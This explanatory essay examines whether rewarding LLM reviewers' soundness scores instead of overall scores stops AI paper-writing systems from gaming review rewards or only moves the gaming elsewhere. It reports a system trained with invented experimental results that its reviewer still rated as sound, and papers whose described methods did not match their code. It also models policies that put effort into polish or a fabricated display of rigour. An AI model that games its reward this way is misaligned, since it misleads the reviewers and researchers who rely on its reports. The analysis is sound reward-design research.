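# Whether rewarding soundness separately removes the gaming of research presentation or moves it

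## Review scores as rewards and the case for scoring soundness alone

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. At the large machine learning conferences, reviewers write comments on each submission and give it several numerical scores. Developers of AI systems that write research papers have a large language model (LLM) act as the reviewer, then train the writing system on its scores or keep the highest-scoring draft.

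A paper's overall score can rise because the paper reads better, even if the research is the same. One possible remedy is to reward only the soundness score, which rates how well the paper's methods and evidence support its claims. This works only if soundness scores depend on the research itself. If confident wording, formal notation and a long experiments section also raise them, a writing system can still game the reward by adding those features instead of improving readability.

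### The review form

Reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rate each submission from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on soundness, presentation, significance and originality, then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. The soundness rating covers the technical claims, the methodology and "whether the central claims of the paper are adequately supported with evidence". The presentation rating covers style, clarity and how well the authors place their work among earlier papers. NeurIPS, another large conference, calls much the same pair of criteria quality and clarity in its *2025 Reviewer Guidelines*. At ICLR, a third large conference, reviewers in 2024 scored soundness, presentation and contribution (how much the paper adds), and gave an overall rating from 1 to 10.

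The overall rating isn't an average of the other scores. ICML lets each reviewer decide how to weigh the criteria and asks them to explain their weighting. It also lists incomprehensible writing among the possible grounds for rejection. ICLR's 2026 guide includes a sample review that recommends rejection for four reasons. Three concern the justification of the algorithm, the existence of the problem and the experiments, and the fourth is that the paper is "imprecise and unpolished".

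ICML tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, since a modest result can still be sound, but it gives no such instruction about presentation. As part of judging soundness, it tells reviewers to consider whether the authors are careful and honest about their work's weaknesses, which reviewers have to judge largely from the prose.

LLM reviewers inherit all this. For instance, the prompt for the automated reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) contains the NeurIPS guidelines and examples of human reviews.

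### How a score becomes a reward

*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early and much-cited version of the loop, with two models. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses it as the example of a generated review serving as a reward signal. The first model, CycleReviewer, was trained on the ICLR 2024 reviews of about 4,200 papers. It simulates several reviewers, each of whom scores soundness, presentation, contribution and the paper overall, and the average overall score is the reward. The second model, CycleResearcher, is the policy, which is the model trained with that reward.

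The policy wrote three papers from the same list of references. CycleReviewer scored them, and the highest and lowest became a pair of preferred and rejected examples. Training then lowered the following loss, from a method named SimPO:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

In this loss, $x$ is the list of references, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing papers, $|y|$ is a paper's length, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, $\gamma$ is the margin by which the winner should lead, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Lowering the loss makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, after adjusting for length. Weng and colleagues added a second term that keeps the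 winning paper's own probability high.

The reviewer's score only determines which draft counts as the winner and does not appear in the formula itself, so training reinforces whatever tends to separate high-scoring drafts from low-scoring ones. If three drafts differ mainly in how they sound, the policy learns to write in the winner's style.

The drafts in this case could not differ in real evidence, because Weng and colleagues had the policy invent its experimental results to speed up training. CycleReviewer still gave papers from the smallest version of CycleResearcher an average soundness rating of 2.71 out of 4, against 2.70 for human preprints and 2.83 for accepted papers. It saw only the text, so it could not detect that nobody had run the experiments. Still, a soundness rating that treats invented support like real support is an awkward basis for a reward.

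Weng and colleagues also tested their method without the reinforcement learning stage (the training on rewarded pairs), and the average overall score fell only from 5.36 to 5.12. Generating 100 papers and keeping the best had a much larger effect, raising the average score from 5.36 to 7.02, well above the 5.69 that CycleReviewer gave to accepted human papers.

Three experts gave papers chosen this way an average of 4.8, far below the 7.02 from the model that chose them and also below the 5.5 average for ICLR 2024 submissions. The experts may have scored lower partly because they were asked to look critically at the experimental design. They also read no unselected drafts, so the study can't show whether selection improved the papers by human standards.

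Developers still build systems around this loop, some of which now run real experiments. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that proposes a method, tests it, drafts a paper and submits the draft to an LLM reviewer. If the overall score is below 8 out of 10, the system plans and runs more experiments, revises the paper and resubmits it. On 49 research problems, the average score from this reviewer rose from 5.2 to 6.9 after one round and 7.6 after two. Scores from a separate LLM reviewer outside the loop averaged 5.6, 5.8 and 5.7 at the same three stages. The separate reviewer's acceptance rate rose from 49% to 73.5% in the first round, then fell to 69.4% in the second.

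The first round looks like a real improvement, or at least one that two reviewers could see. The second looks different because the reviewer in the loop raised its score by 0.7 points while the outside reviewer did not raise its score at all. The extra experiments make it hard to say how much of either change came from better evidence and how much from better presentation.

*PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026), another Google system, holds the evidence nearly fixed because it only writes the paper, starting from a summary of an idea and a finished log of experimental results. It keeps a revision if a simulated reviewer's overall score rises, and uses the criterion scores to settle ties. This refinement raised overall scores by 0.88 points on papers from one conference and 1.61 on papers from another, and simulated acceptance rates by 19 and 22 percentage points. Song and colleagues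 attribute the gains to corrections to clarity and presentation. Some increase in that reviewer's scores was almost guaranteed, because the system discards any revision that lowers them. However, other LLM judges also preferred the refined drafts in about 80% of comparisons and rated the rest as ties.

Other papers describe similar selection loops. In *APRES* (2026), a system rewrites a paper's text under instructions to leave the results alone, and carries the best-scoring version into the next round. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports that scores from its own AI reviewer rose from 5.37 to 6.53 across 30 papers. The 6.53 is based on each paper's best revision, and the highest of several noisy scores would be somewhat higher even if nothing had improved. An outside LLM reviewer also scored the later versions higher, which is evidence that the rise wasn't a quirk of one reviewer, but does little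 to rule out that both reviewers might favor polish.

### The case for separation

All this makes the overall rating look like a poor target. A policy can raise it by adding a control experiment or by tidying the introduction, and tidying takes less effort. Because both changes raise the same score, training and selection favor whichever raises it more for the effort, even if nobody intends that result.

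A soundness reward would stop directly rewarding tidying. It would also give an LLM reviewer a more definite task, judging whether the evidence supports the central claims rather than whether the paper deserves acceptance. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue along these lines for training AI reviewers on soundness alone. They take from the journal TMLR the view that reviewing serves to judge soundness, interestingness and clarity, and they hold that soundness is the most important and objective of the three.

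The change would be easy to make because CycleReviewer already produces a soundness rating. A designer could pick winners and losers by that rating and leave the rest of the training alone. *MMReview* (Gao, Ruan et al., 2025), a benchmark for LLM reviewers, already treats soundness and presentation as separate scoring tasks. Any signal built from one or more such ratings is a criterion-level reward, and the designer decides how much each rating counts. Presentation can count for little or nothing, or it can have a minimum score, so that papers must be readable but gain nothing from further polish. Even if the presentation rating is left out of the reward, the designer can monitor whether it rises while soundness stays the same.

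This is a good argument, but its weak point is the assumption that reviewers who give two scores have made two separate judgments. If a reviewer's general impression of a paper colors every score, which is known as a halo effect, presentation would still influence the soundness rating. The review form may not help much. ICML requires a written justification when a reviewer rates soundness "fair" or "poor", but not "good" or "excellent", so a reviewer who can't find the flaw in a well-presented paper can rate it "good" without explaining why.

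Even soundness, the most objective criterion, is hard to judge. Ryu and colleagues collected some 23,000 criticisms of papers' soundness, about three fifths from human reviewers and the rest from an LLM. Using an LLM grader, they found that 45% of the criticisms rested on wrong or doubtful premises. Their system rewards a reviewer for sound and serious criticisms. They didn't train a paper-writing policy on soundness ratings, so their work supports choosing soundness as the criterion but doesn't test it as a reward for authors.

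### What counts as gaming

Presentation gaming means raising a paper's score by changing how it describes the work without improving the work. Good writing isn't gaming, because a presentation rating that rises when a paper becomes clearer is accurate. Good writing helps science as well as the reader, since, as NeurIPS reminds its 2026 reviewers, a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce the results.

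Clearer writing can legitimately earn a higher soundness rating. The reviewer in ICLR's sample rejection lists eleven questions about the experiments, including how the authors tuned their parameters and why they made so few runs. Answering such questions in the text would give readers something to check. The worrying gains come from edits like changing "suggests" to "demonstrates", which can raise the score without adding support for the claims.

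A switch to a soundness reward could then end in three ways:

- Gaming is removed if gains from presentation disappear and no other empty gains replace them.
- Displacement is a fall in one kind of gaming accompanied by a rise in another. Here the likely destination is the appearance of rigor: features that suggest careful work, such as certain wording, formal notation or many ablations, whether or not the work is careful.
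- A mixed result is also possible, where general polish stops paying and the appearance of rigor pays something, but less than polish used to. That would still be progress.

Gaming that has moved from presentation to soundness is hard to spot because real and invented ablations can look the same. Nam and colleagues present *ScientistTwo*'s 9 figures and 12 tables, compared with 4 and 2 for an earlier system, as a sign of broader experiments and greater rigor. Their system ran those experiments, but a policy that can invent its results, as CycleResearcher could, can add the same tables without running any.

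### Three tests

The cleanest test of whether a soundness rating depends on wording is a content-preserving rewrite, a version of a paper with different wording or emphasis but the same methods, data and results. Song and colleagues compared drafts written from the same summaries, logs and figures for 100 ICLR papers. One LLM reviewer gave drafts from a single model call an average soundness rating of 1.76, *PaperOrchestra*'s drafts 2.12 and the original papers 2.76. On a set of computer vision papers, a different LLM reviewer rated *PaperOrchestra*'s drafts slightly above the originals for soundness, 2.91 to 2.87. These scores are a reason to doubt that soundness ratings are independent of the writing, although the drafts weren't content-preserving rewrites. A weak draft may leave out results or garble the method, and a reviewer should mark that down.

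The rating also has to drop when someone damages the science, for example by removing a control, breaking a proof or making up the data. Ideally, it should drop by more than it moves when someone rewrites the abstract. A reviewer that gave every paper a 3 would pass the wording test perfectly but be useless as a reward.

Another test is whether real soundness rises when a system optimizes the rating. A reviewer could do well on both of the other tests with ordinary papers and still fail this one, because the system searches for drafts that score well and may find kinds of paper that no tester thought to try. This test needs a measure of soundness other than the rating, such as expert judgment or a check of the paper against its code and data. Nam and colleagues ran checks of that sort on *ScientistTwo*'s papers. They found that 11 of 50 papers described a method that didn't match the code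 when the system had no agent dedicated to that problem. A reviewer with only the manuscript has little chance of seeing such a mismatch.

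## A model of when gaming disappears and when it moves

A simple model can show how a switch to a soundness reward might remove gaming, move it, or do some of each. An author, or a policy in training, has a fixed amount of effort $E$ to divide among three activities. Real rigor, $r$, is work such as running a missing control. Polish, $p$, makes the prose read better. Display, $d$, adds to the appearance of rigor without testing anything. The reward is a weighted sum of square roots:

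$$R = w_r\sqrt{r} + w_p\sqrt{p} + w_d\sqrt{d}, \qquad r + p + d = E$$

The square roots give diminishing returns, so four times the effort on an activity only doubles what it earns. Each weight is how strongly the reviewer responds to an activity, which can differ from the importance a designer meant to give it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap in rewards that average an LLM judge's scores on several criteria. If the judge scores responses that meet a criterion $\Delta$ higher on average than those that don't, a criterion with a nominal weight of $w$ enters the expected reward with a weight of $w\Delta$, so equal nominal weights needn't give equal influence.

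At the best division of effort, moving a little effort from one activity to another can't raise the reward. The last bit of effort must therefore earn the same everywhere. For rigor it earns the derivative of $w_r\sqrt{r}$, which is $w_r/(2\sqrt{r})$. Setting this equal to a common value $\mu$ gives $r = w_r^2/(4\mu^2)$, and the same step works for $p$ and $d$. Since the three efforts add up to $E$,

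$$r = E\,\frac{w_r^2}{w_r^2 + w_p^2 + w_d^2}$$

with matching formulas for $p$ and $d$. Effort is proportional to the squared weight, so an activity with twice the weight gets four times the effort.

A language model in training doesn't plan a budget. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use almost the same set-up for AI systems in general and assume only that the system behaves as if it were solving such a problem. That assumption seems fair for training that keeps reinforcing whatever scores best.

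### A worked example

Suppose there are 10 units of effort. The weights in this table are invented to show how the model works and aren't estimates of how any reviewer behaves.

| Reward | Weights on rigor, polish, display | Rigor | Polish | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 1, 2, 1.5 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Soundness rating | 1, 0.2, 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| Overall plus soundness | 2, 2.2, 3 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
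| Soundness, with checks on display | 1, 0.2, 0.5 | 7.8 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

Replacing the overall rating with the soundness rating frees 5.4 units of effort from polish, of which 3.7 go to display and 1.7 to rigor. Gaming has moved from polish to display, but the research is also better, with more than twice as much effort going into it. Whether the switch looks like a success or a failure therefore depends on whether it is judged only by the research or only by the displacement.

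How the freed effort splits between display and rigor depends on how heavily the reviewer weighs each. Under both ratings, the reviewer weighs display 1.5 times as heavily as rigor, so display gets 2.25 times as much effort as rigor before and after the switch. Real rigor would end up about where it started if a reviewer who scores only soundness instead responded to display 2.5 times as strongly as to rigor, perhaps because the form now draws attention to signs of care.

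A more cautious designer might keep the overall rating and add the soundness rating to it. This gives only about half the gain in rigor, because the overall rating still rewards polish.

The largest change comes from cutting the weight on display to 0.5, which a designer might achieve by checking tables against code and logs. Combined with the soundness reward, this raises rigor to 7.8. If the designer made the same cut but kept the overall rating, rigor would reach only 1.9, because most of the effort would go back into polish.

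### Rewarding a task by not rewarding its rivals

Rigor doubles even though its weight is 1 under both the overall and the soundness rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer pays a worker according to noisy measures of performance, and the worker divides attention among several tasks. The employer can encourage a task by paying for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. A soundness reward encourages rigor in the second way.

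Their leading example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. The best rate of pay for measured results is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + \rho\,\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. The $C$ terms describe how the teacher's private cost of effort curves, $\rho$ is the teacher's aversion to risk, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the test. The important term, $C_{12}$, is positive when the tasks compete, meaning effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. The employer should pay less for test scores when the tasks compete more or the unmeasured task is more valuable, and the right rate can be zero or negative. If the tasks help each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and the rate should go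 up.

In the limiting case where a reviewer can see display but not rigor, the soundness rating is like the test score, and rewarding it strongly could be worse than not rewarding it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a building contractor, where the owner can measure the contractor's punctuality but not their care. If the job is worthless without care, a flat fee is better than any bonus for punctuality.

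The flat fee works on the assumption that people will do some work without extra pay. The equivalent for a policy is the care it already takes before training on review scores. If it takes little care, dropping the reward won't produce much rigor either.

They also find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A designer could do the same by having one model run the experiments and another write them up from a fixed log, as in *PaperOrchestra*. The writing model could then optimize for readability without taking effort away from the research.

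Wang and Huang apply this multitask theory to AI training. They prove that an agent optimized on an incomplete evaluation puts less than the ideal effort into the qualities the evaluation misses, at least when effort is equally productive everywhere. It puts too much effort into any quality that the evaluator weighs more heavily than the designer does. Display fits this description well, because a designer places almost no value on it for its own sake.

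They call reward hacking a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug. Because of what they compare, I don't think this is a case against any change to the reward.

Their benchmark is the ideal division of effort, and a reward can fall short of it and still bring large improvements. All four rewards in the table leave some gaming, but rigor ranges from 1.4 to 7.8.

### When real work can win

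The example depends on diminishing returns. If the reward were a plain weighted sum of the efforts, without the square roots, all 10 units would go to the activity with the highest weight. That would be polish under the overall rating, display under the soundness rating, and rigor under the soundness rating with checks on display. Without those checks, rewarding soundness would move all the gaming from polish to display and wouldn't improve the research. If returns diminish more slowly than in the example, with each effort raised to the power 0.8 instead of 0.5, the soundness reward yields only 1.2 units of rigor and 8.8 of display.

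Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can induce improvement instead of gaming. In their model, an evaluator sees only certain features, such as test scores, and several kinds of effort can raise the same feature. Real and fake effort add together before returns diminish. If there is a single score, and one unit of display raises the soundness rating as much as 1.5 units of rigor, the policy can get the same rating with two thirds of the effort by faking. It then does no real work, however steeply returns diminish.

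The square-root model is more realistic for a reviewer who is less impressed by the tenth table than by the first but still responds separately to a well-designed control. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model is more realistic for one who can't tell a real ablation from an invented one.

Their classroom example shows how rewarding two scores together can discourage gaming. Each unit of effort spent studying counts 2 toward both the test and the homework. Cheating on the test counts 3 toward the test alone, and copying homework counts 3 toward the homework alone. Cheating is therefore the best way to raise either score by itself. But matching one unit of study on both scores takes two thirds of a unit of each kind of cheating, or 1.33 units in all, so raising both takes less effort by studying. If the two scores respond alike, any grade that gives the test between one third and two thirds of the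 weight makes studying the best plan. If studying counted only 1 toward each score, matching a unit of it would take 0.67 units of cheating, and no grading rule that rewards higher scores could get the student to study.

A second score helps when rigor raises both scores and the trick that fakes one doesn't fake the other. The presentation rating is a poor candidate because polish raises it more readily than rigor does. A check that reruns the code is a better candidate. Suppose each unit of display adds 1.5 to the soundness rating, each unit of forging the code's output adds 2 to the check, and each unit of rigor adds 1 to both. Faking raises either score alone more than rigor does, but matching the effect of one unit of rigor on both scores would take 1.17 units of faking. With a suitable weighting, rigor would therefore raise the combined score more than either kind of faking.

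Finding that weighting requires knowing how easily each score can be faked. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume the agent understands the rule, whereas a policy has to learn it from scored drafts. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this line of work to agents with incomplete information and more general costs of effort.

### Adding scores or taking the lowest

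Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some rule that rewards higher feature values can induce a given division of effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, so a designer who doesn't know them may still prefer another way of combining scores that does less damage when the weights are wrong.

An obvious candidate is to reward only the lowest score. Suppose a reviewer scored rigor, polish and display separately, using the overall-rating weights from the table. The policy would even out the three scores by putting the most effort where the reviewer responds least. Rigor would get 5.9 units of effort, polish 1.5 and display 2.6, compared with 1.4, 5.5 and 3.1 if the reward were the sum of the scores.

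That requires a separate score for rigor, but real reviewers give a soundness rating that mixes rigor with display. Suppose the presentation rating is $2\sqrt{p}$ and the soundness rating has the weights from the table. If the reward is the sum of the two ratings, the policy puts 1.2 units of effort into rigor, 6.0 into polish and 2.8 into display. If the reward is the lower of the two, the split is 1.5, 5.0 and 3.5. Using the minimum stops the policy from making up for poor soundness with ever more polish, but within the soundness rating, display still gets 2.25 times as much effort as rigor.

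*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the choice of rule in training, using medical advice instead of papers. An LLM judge checked each answer from a small model against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum. The model's score on criteria of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers grouped the training criteria and counted a group only if every criterion in it was met, the model scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria, recovering about a third of the loss.

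They also edited the untrained model's answers to see what each reward favored. With the summed reward, naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the score. Naming an item without analyzing it is much like including a table that tests nothing, so a soundness reward built as a long checklist, with points for error bars, ablations and proofs, could encourage the same behavior.

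Not every criterion has to be all-or-nothing. Partial credit within a similar set of groups did about as well as strict grouping, and so did a single score for the whole list. Putting all the criteria into one strict group also left less to learn from, because every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the batches. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise uses a weighted sum. Soundness could serve as an essential criterion for papers, although a paper that convincingly appeared sound would still pass.

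### Scores that measure skill at gaming

Scores also have to distinguish good papers from bad ones, so differences between authors matter. If every author gamed equally well, every score would rise by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study people who differ both in their natural action, which is what they would do without any incentive, and in how easily they can inflate it. As the incentive grows, observers learn more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

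Their follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), puts this into a formula:

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

The evaluator sees $x$. For papers, $\eta$ would be the soundness that a paper displays without gaming, $\gamma$ the author's gaming ability, $m$ how easy manipulation is, and $\beta$ how strongly the evaluator's decision responds to $x$. Suppose $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are independent and have equal variance, and $m$ is 1. True differences in soundness then account for half the variation in $x$ when $\beta$ is 1 and for 80% when $\beta$ is 0.5. Frankel and Kartik conclude that an evaluator should commit to responding less strongly than the data seem to justify, because this makes the data more trustworthy.

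This advice doesn't carry over directly to training. CycleResearcher's training used scores only to pick winning and losing drafts, so halving every score would change nothing. A designer would have to reduce the pressure another way, such as by generating fewer candidates or giving other evidence more weight. Another difference is that Frankel and Kartik's evaluator cares only about accuracy and treats all extra effort as waste, whereas a training reward is supposed to induce real rigor, and a weaker reward may induce less of it.

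### Why display can be informative, and what cheap text does to it

Display can still help an evaluator judge quality. In the signalling theory that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, a difficult action can reveal quality if it is easier for better candidates. Frankel and Kartik note that under this condition manipulation needn't destroy any information, because people of different quality choose different actions and the evaluator can tell them apart.

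Ablation tables may once have helped reviewers tell careful teams from careless ones. Suppose that looking rigorous is worth 2 units to an author. For a team that has run its ablations, writing them up takes 1 unit of effort. For a careless team, the effort of inventing a consistent set of results and the risk of exposure add up to 3 units. Only the careful team includes the tables, so a reviewer who rewards them is rewarding rigor. If a language model cuts both figures to 0.1, both teams include the tables, and reviewers can no longer use them to tell the teams apart. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a display of rigor stays informative only while the effort and risk of faking it outweigh the reward.

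*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tests what happens next in hiring, using applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before LLMs spread, a more closely tailored application predicted more effort and a better chance of completing the job. An application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. After LLMs spread, tailoring no longer predicted success, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. In a simulated market without this signal, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

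*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after the platform introduced an AI writing tool. Employers turned instead to work histories, which an applicant can't produce with a writing tool. An LLM reviewer with fixed weights, by contrast, keeps rewarding the old signal until someone retrains it.

The evidence from research papers is harder to interpret. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among preprints without signs of LLM help, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted ones. Review scores at ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

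Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak work. But they measure quality by publication and reviewers' scores, and reviewers who marked these papers down can't have been entirely fooled. The result is better evidence that complex prose no longer indicates quality than that it fooled reviewers. The study isn't causal, and it identifies LLM use from abstracts alone. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, also cautions against treating LLM help as simply a marker of poor scholarship.

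Tables and proofs may resist gaming longer than prose, but not if a reviewer sees only the manuscript. Inventing a table takes no more effort than writing text, while an honest table requires running the experiment first. For a table to signal soundness, the honest version must be easier to produce than the fake. Requiring matching code and logs could make it easier, because a team that ran the experiment already has them and a team that didn't must forge them.

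Even a good check can lose its value as a signal if authors can use it before they submit. In the economic model of *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026), a pass mark that everyone can obtain with AI no longer distinguishes between authors, although the underlying quality of their work stays the same. A policy in training is in much the same position, since it can try draft after draft against its reviewer. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models authors, reviewers and editors together and concludes that editors should monitor more and select less stringently when AI makes polish easy to produce and reviews less informative.

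## The halo effect and what human soundness ratings respond to

The worked example in the previous section used invented weights for rigor, polish and display. To find the real weights, we have to look at how human reviewers behave. Their behavior matters even when an LLM gives the score, because developers train LLM reviewers on human ratings and judge them by how well they agree with those ratings. If polish raises people's soundness ratings, that bias can pass into the reward.

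### A general impression in every score

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike published *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, a study of how army officers rated the men under them. The officers gave separate ratings for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. For three of the raters, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. (A correlation of 1 means two ratings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no tendency to rise or fall together.) Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too similar to reflect the men's actual qualities. He concluded that an officer thought of a man as generally good or poor and let that opinion influence every rating, an effect he called a halo.

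The inference isn't certain, since fit and energetic men may really make better leaders. In *Ubiquitous Halo*, a 1981 review, William Cooper separated true halo, the actual correlation between qualities, from illusory halo, the correlation that raters add. The two are also hard to separate in ratings of papers, because a team that runs its controls carefully probably proofreads carefully too, and a muddled experiment is hard to describe clearly.

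A little algebra shows why correlated scores can't settle the matter. Suppose a reviewer's soundness rating $S$ and presentation rating $P$ are

$$S = s + g + e_S, \qquad P = p + g + e_P$$

where $s$ and $p$ are the paper's real qualities, $g$ is a general impression that goes beyond them, and the $e$ terms are unrelated errors. If $g$ is independent of $s$ and $p$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,P) = \mathrm{Cov}(s,p) + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

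A table of ratings shows how strongly soundness and presentation ratings vary together, but not how much of that comes from a halo effect. For example, two conferences could both have an error variance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.4 between the two ratings. At the first, there is no halo, and papers' real soundness and presentation quality each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. At the second, the real qualities are uncorrelated and have a variance of 0.5 each, while reviewers' general impression of a paper adds a variance of 0.5 to both ratings. General impression therefore accounts for 40% of the variance in soundness ratings at the second conference and none at the first.

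A second reviewer for the same paper makes it somewhat easier to separate halo from real correlation. If each reviewer's general impression is specific to that reviewer, one reviewer's soundness rating and another's presentation rating can be correlated only through the paper's real qualities. Any extra correlation between the two ratings within a single review is then halo. But if polish impresses nearly everyone, reviewers share part of the general impression $g$, and this comparison doesn't detect that part.

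When soundness ratings are used as a reward, the dangerous part of the halo effect is the part reviewers share, because a policy can learn a style that raises most reviewers' ratings but can't learn to suit one reviewer's mood. Detecting this requires rewriting papers in a different style without changing their content, then comparing the soundness ratings.

Academics show something like a halo effect when they rate each other's reviews. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes an experiment in which authors scored the reviews of their own papers. Reviews that recommended acceptance scored 1.4 points higher on a 7-point scale than reviews that recommended rejection. They also scored about a point higher, out of 5, on separate criteria, including understanding and substantiation. Scoring these criteria separately didn't stop authors from rewarding a verdict they liked, although reviewers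 who recommended rejection may sometimes have understood the paper less well.

### Criterion scores at ICLR

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, analyzed 75,859 reviews of submissions to ICLR 2026. They fitted a function that predicts a reviewer's overall rating from the scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, assuming only that raising one of these scores never lowers the prediction. They compared the criteria using Shapley values, which credit each criterion with its average improvement to the prediction across the possible combinations of the others. Contribution accounted for 47% of the predictive power, soundness for the second-largest share, and presentation for the smallest.

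Polish may matter more than this suggests, because the calculation starts from the scores that reviewers wrote down. If good prose led a reviewer to raise the soundness and contribution scores, the analysis would attribute the effect of the prose to those two criteria. A reviewer who decided on acceptance first and then filled in criterion scores to match could produce much the same data.

How much the overall rating rises with one criterion also depends on the scores for the other two. One more point on a criterion went with a rise of about 0.4 points in the overall rating when the other two scores were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 points when they were 3 or 4. So under an overall reward, an extra point for presentation is worth most to a paper that already looks sound and important.

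*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that overall ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025 correlate most strongly with contribution, then with soundness. It also reports average scores by outcome, including orals and spotlights, the highest tiers of accepted papers.

| Outcome | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
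| Oral | 3.21 | 3.19 | 3.13 |
| Spotlight | 3.09 | 3.07 | 2.95 |
| Poster | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.67 |
| Rejected | 2.51 | 2.55 | 2.27 |
| Withdrawn | 2.34 | 2.40 | 2.08 |

The averages for soundness and presentation are never more than 0.06 apart, while contribution is up to 0.26 below soundness. This looks like a halo effect, but it could have other causes. Careful teams may do sound work and also present it well. Since weakness in either can get a paper rejected, rejected papers would average lower on both scores even if reviewers judged the two separately. Averages over thousands of reviews also don't show how often an individual reviewer gave a paper a 4 for one and a 2 for the other.

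Reviewers' written comments give a rough idea of what they care about. Kargaran and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the strengths and weaknesses in reviews by topic, then predicted the overall rating from the topics and the length of the comments. Criticism of novelty had the largest average coefficient, 0.47, followed by criticism of the experiments at 0.32. Praise for the writing and criticism of the methodology both had 0.23. The predictions were only moderately accurate, so the order of the topics is more reliable than the exact coefficients.

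Their data also show a more mundane problem with soundness ratings, which is that reviewers often don't update them. At ICLR 2025, reviewers raised the overall rating in 10,728 reviews after the initial round, when authors could reply. They changed the soundness rating in only 12% of those reviews and the presentation rating in 9%, and in about 72% they changed only the overall rating. Some of these reviewers must have changed their minds about something other than soundness, but many probably accepted a new experiment or a clarification and didn't update the other ratings. A model trained on the published soundness ratings is therefore partly trained on reviewers' first impressions.

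Conferences have tried to keep criteria separate by instructing reviewers to do so. On its review form, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2023) asked reviewers to score soundness and excitement separately, and not to consider novelty or excitement when rating soundness. In explaining the change, ACL said that an author who gets a 2 for soundness and a 4 for excitement knows to revise, while one with the opposite scores was merely unlucky in the reviewers' tastes. This is a sensible way to separate soundness from taste, but separating soundness from prose is harder because reviewers learn about the methods by reading the prose.

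### An attempt to measure halo directly

If raw correlations mix real overlap with halo, one option is to estimate the real part and subtract it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for LLMs that grade student essays, in an audit whose hypotheses and main analyses were fixed before data collection. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 essays from practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five competencies. Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each score from the essay's general quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. For essay $i$, judge $j$ and competency $c$, the standardized residual is

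$$z_{ijc} = \frac{x_{ijc} - \hat{x}_{ijc}}{\sqrt{v_{ijc}}}$$

Here $x$ is the actual score, $\hat{x}$ the predicted score and $v$ the variance the model predicts. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies. The correlation is high when a judge who scores an essay above the model's prediction for grammar also scores it above the predictions for argument and the other competencies.

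The judges averaged 0.26. Sunkavalli computed the same statistic for trained human raters on two sets of English essays from another collection and got between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The judges exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.15 by slightly more than the margin set in advance for saying that they showed more halo than the human raters.
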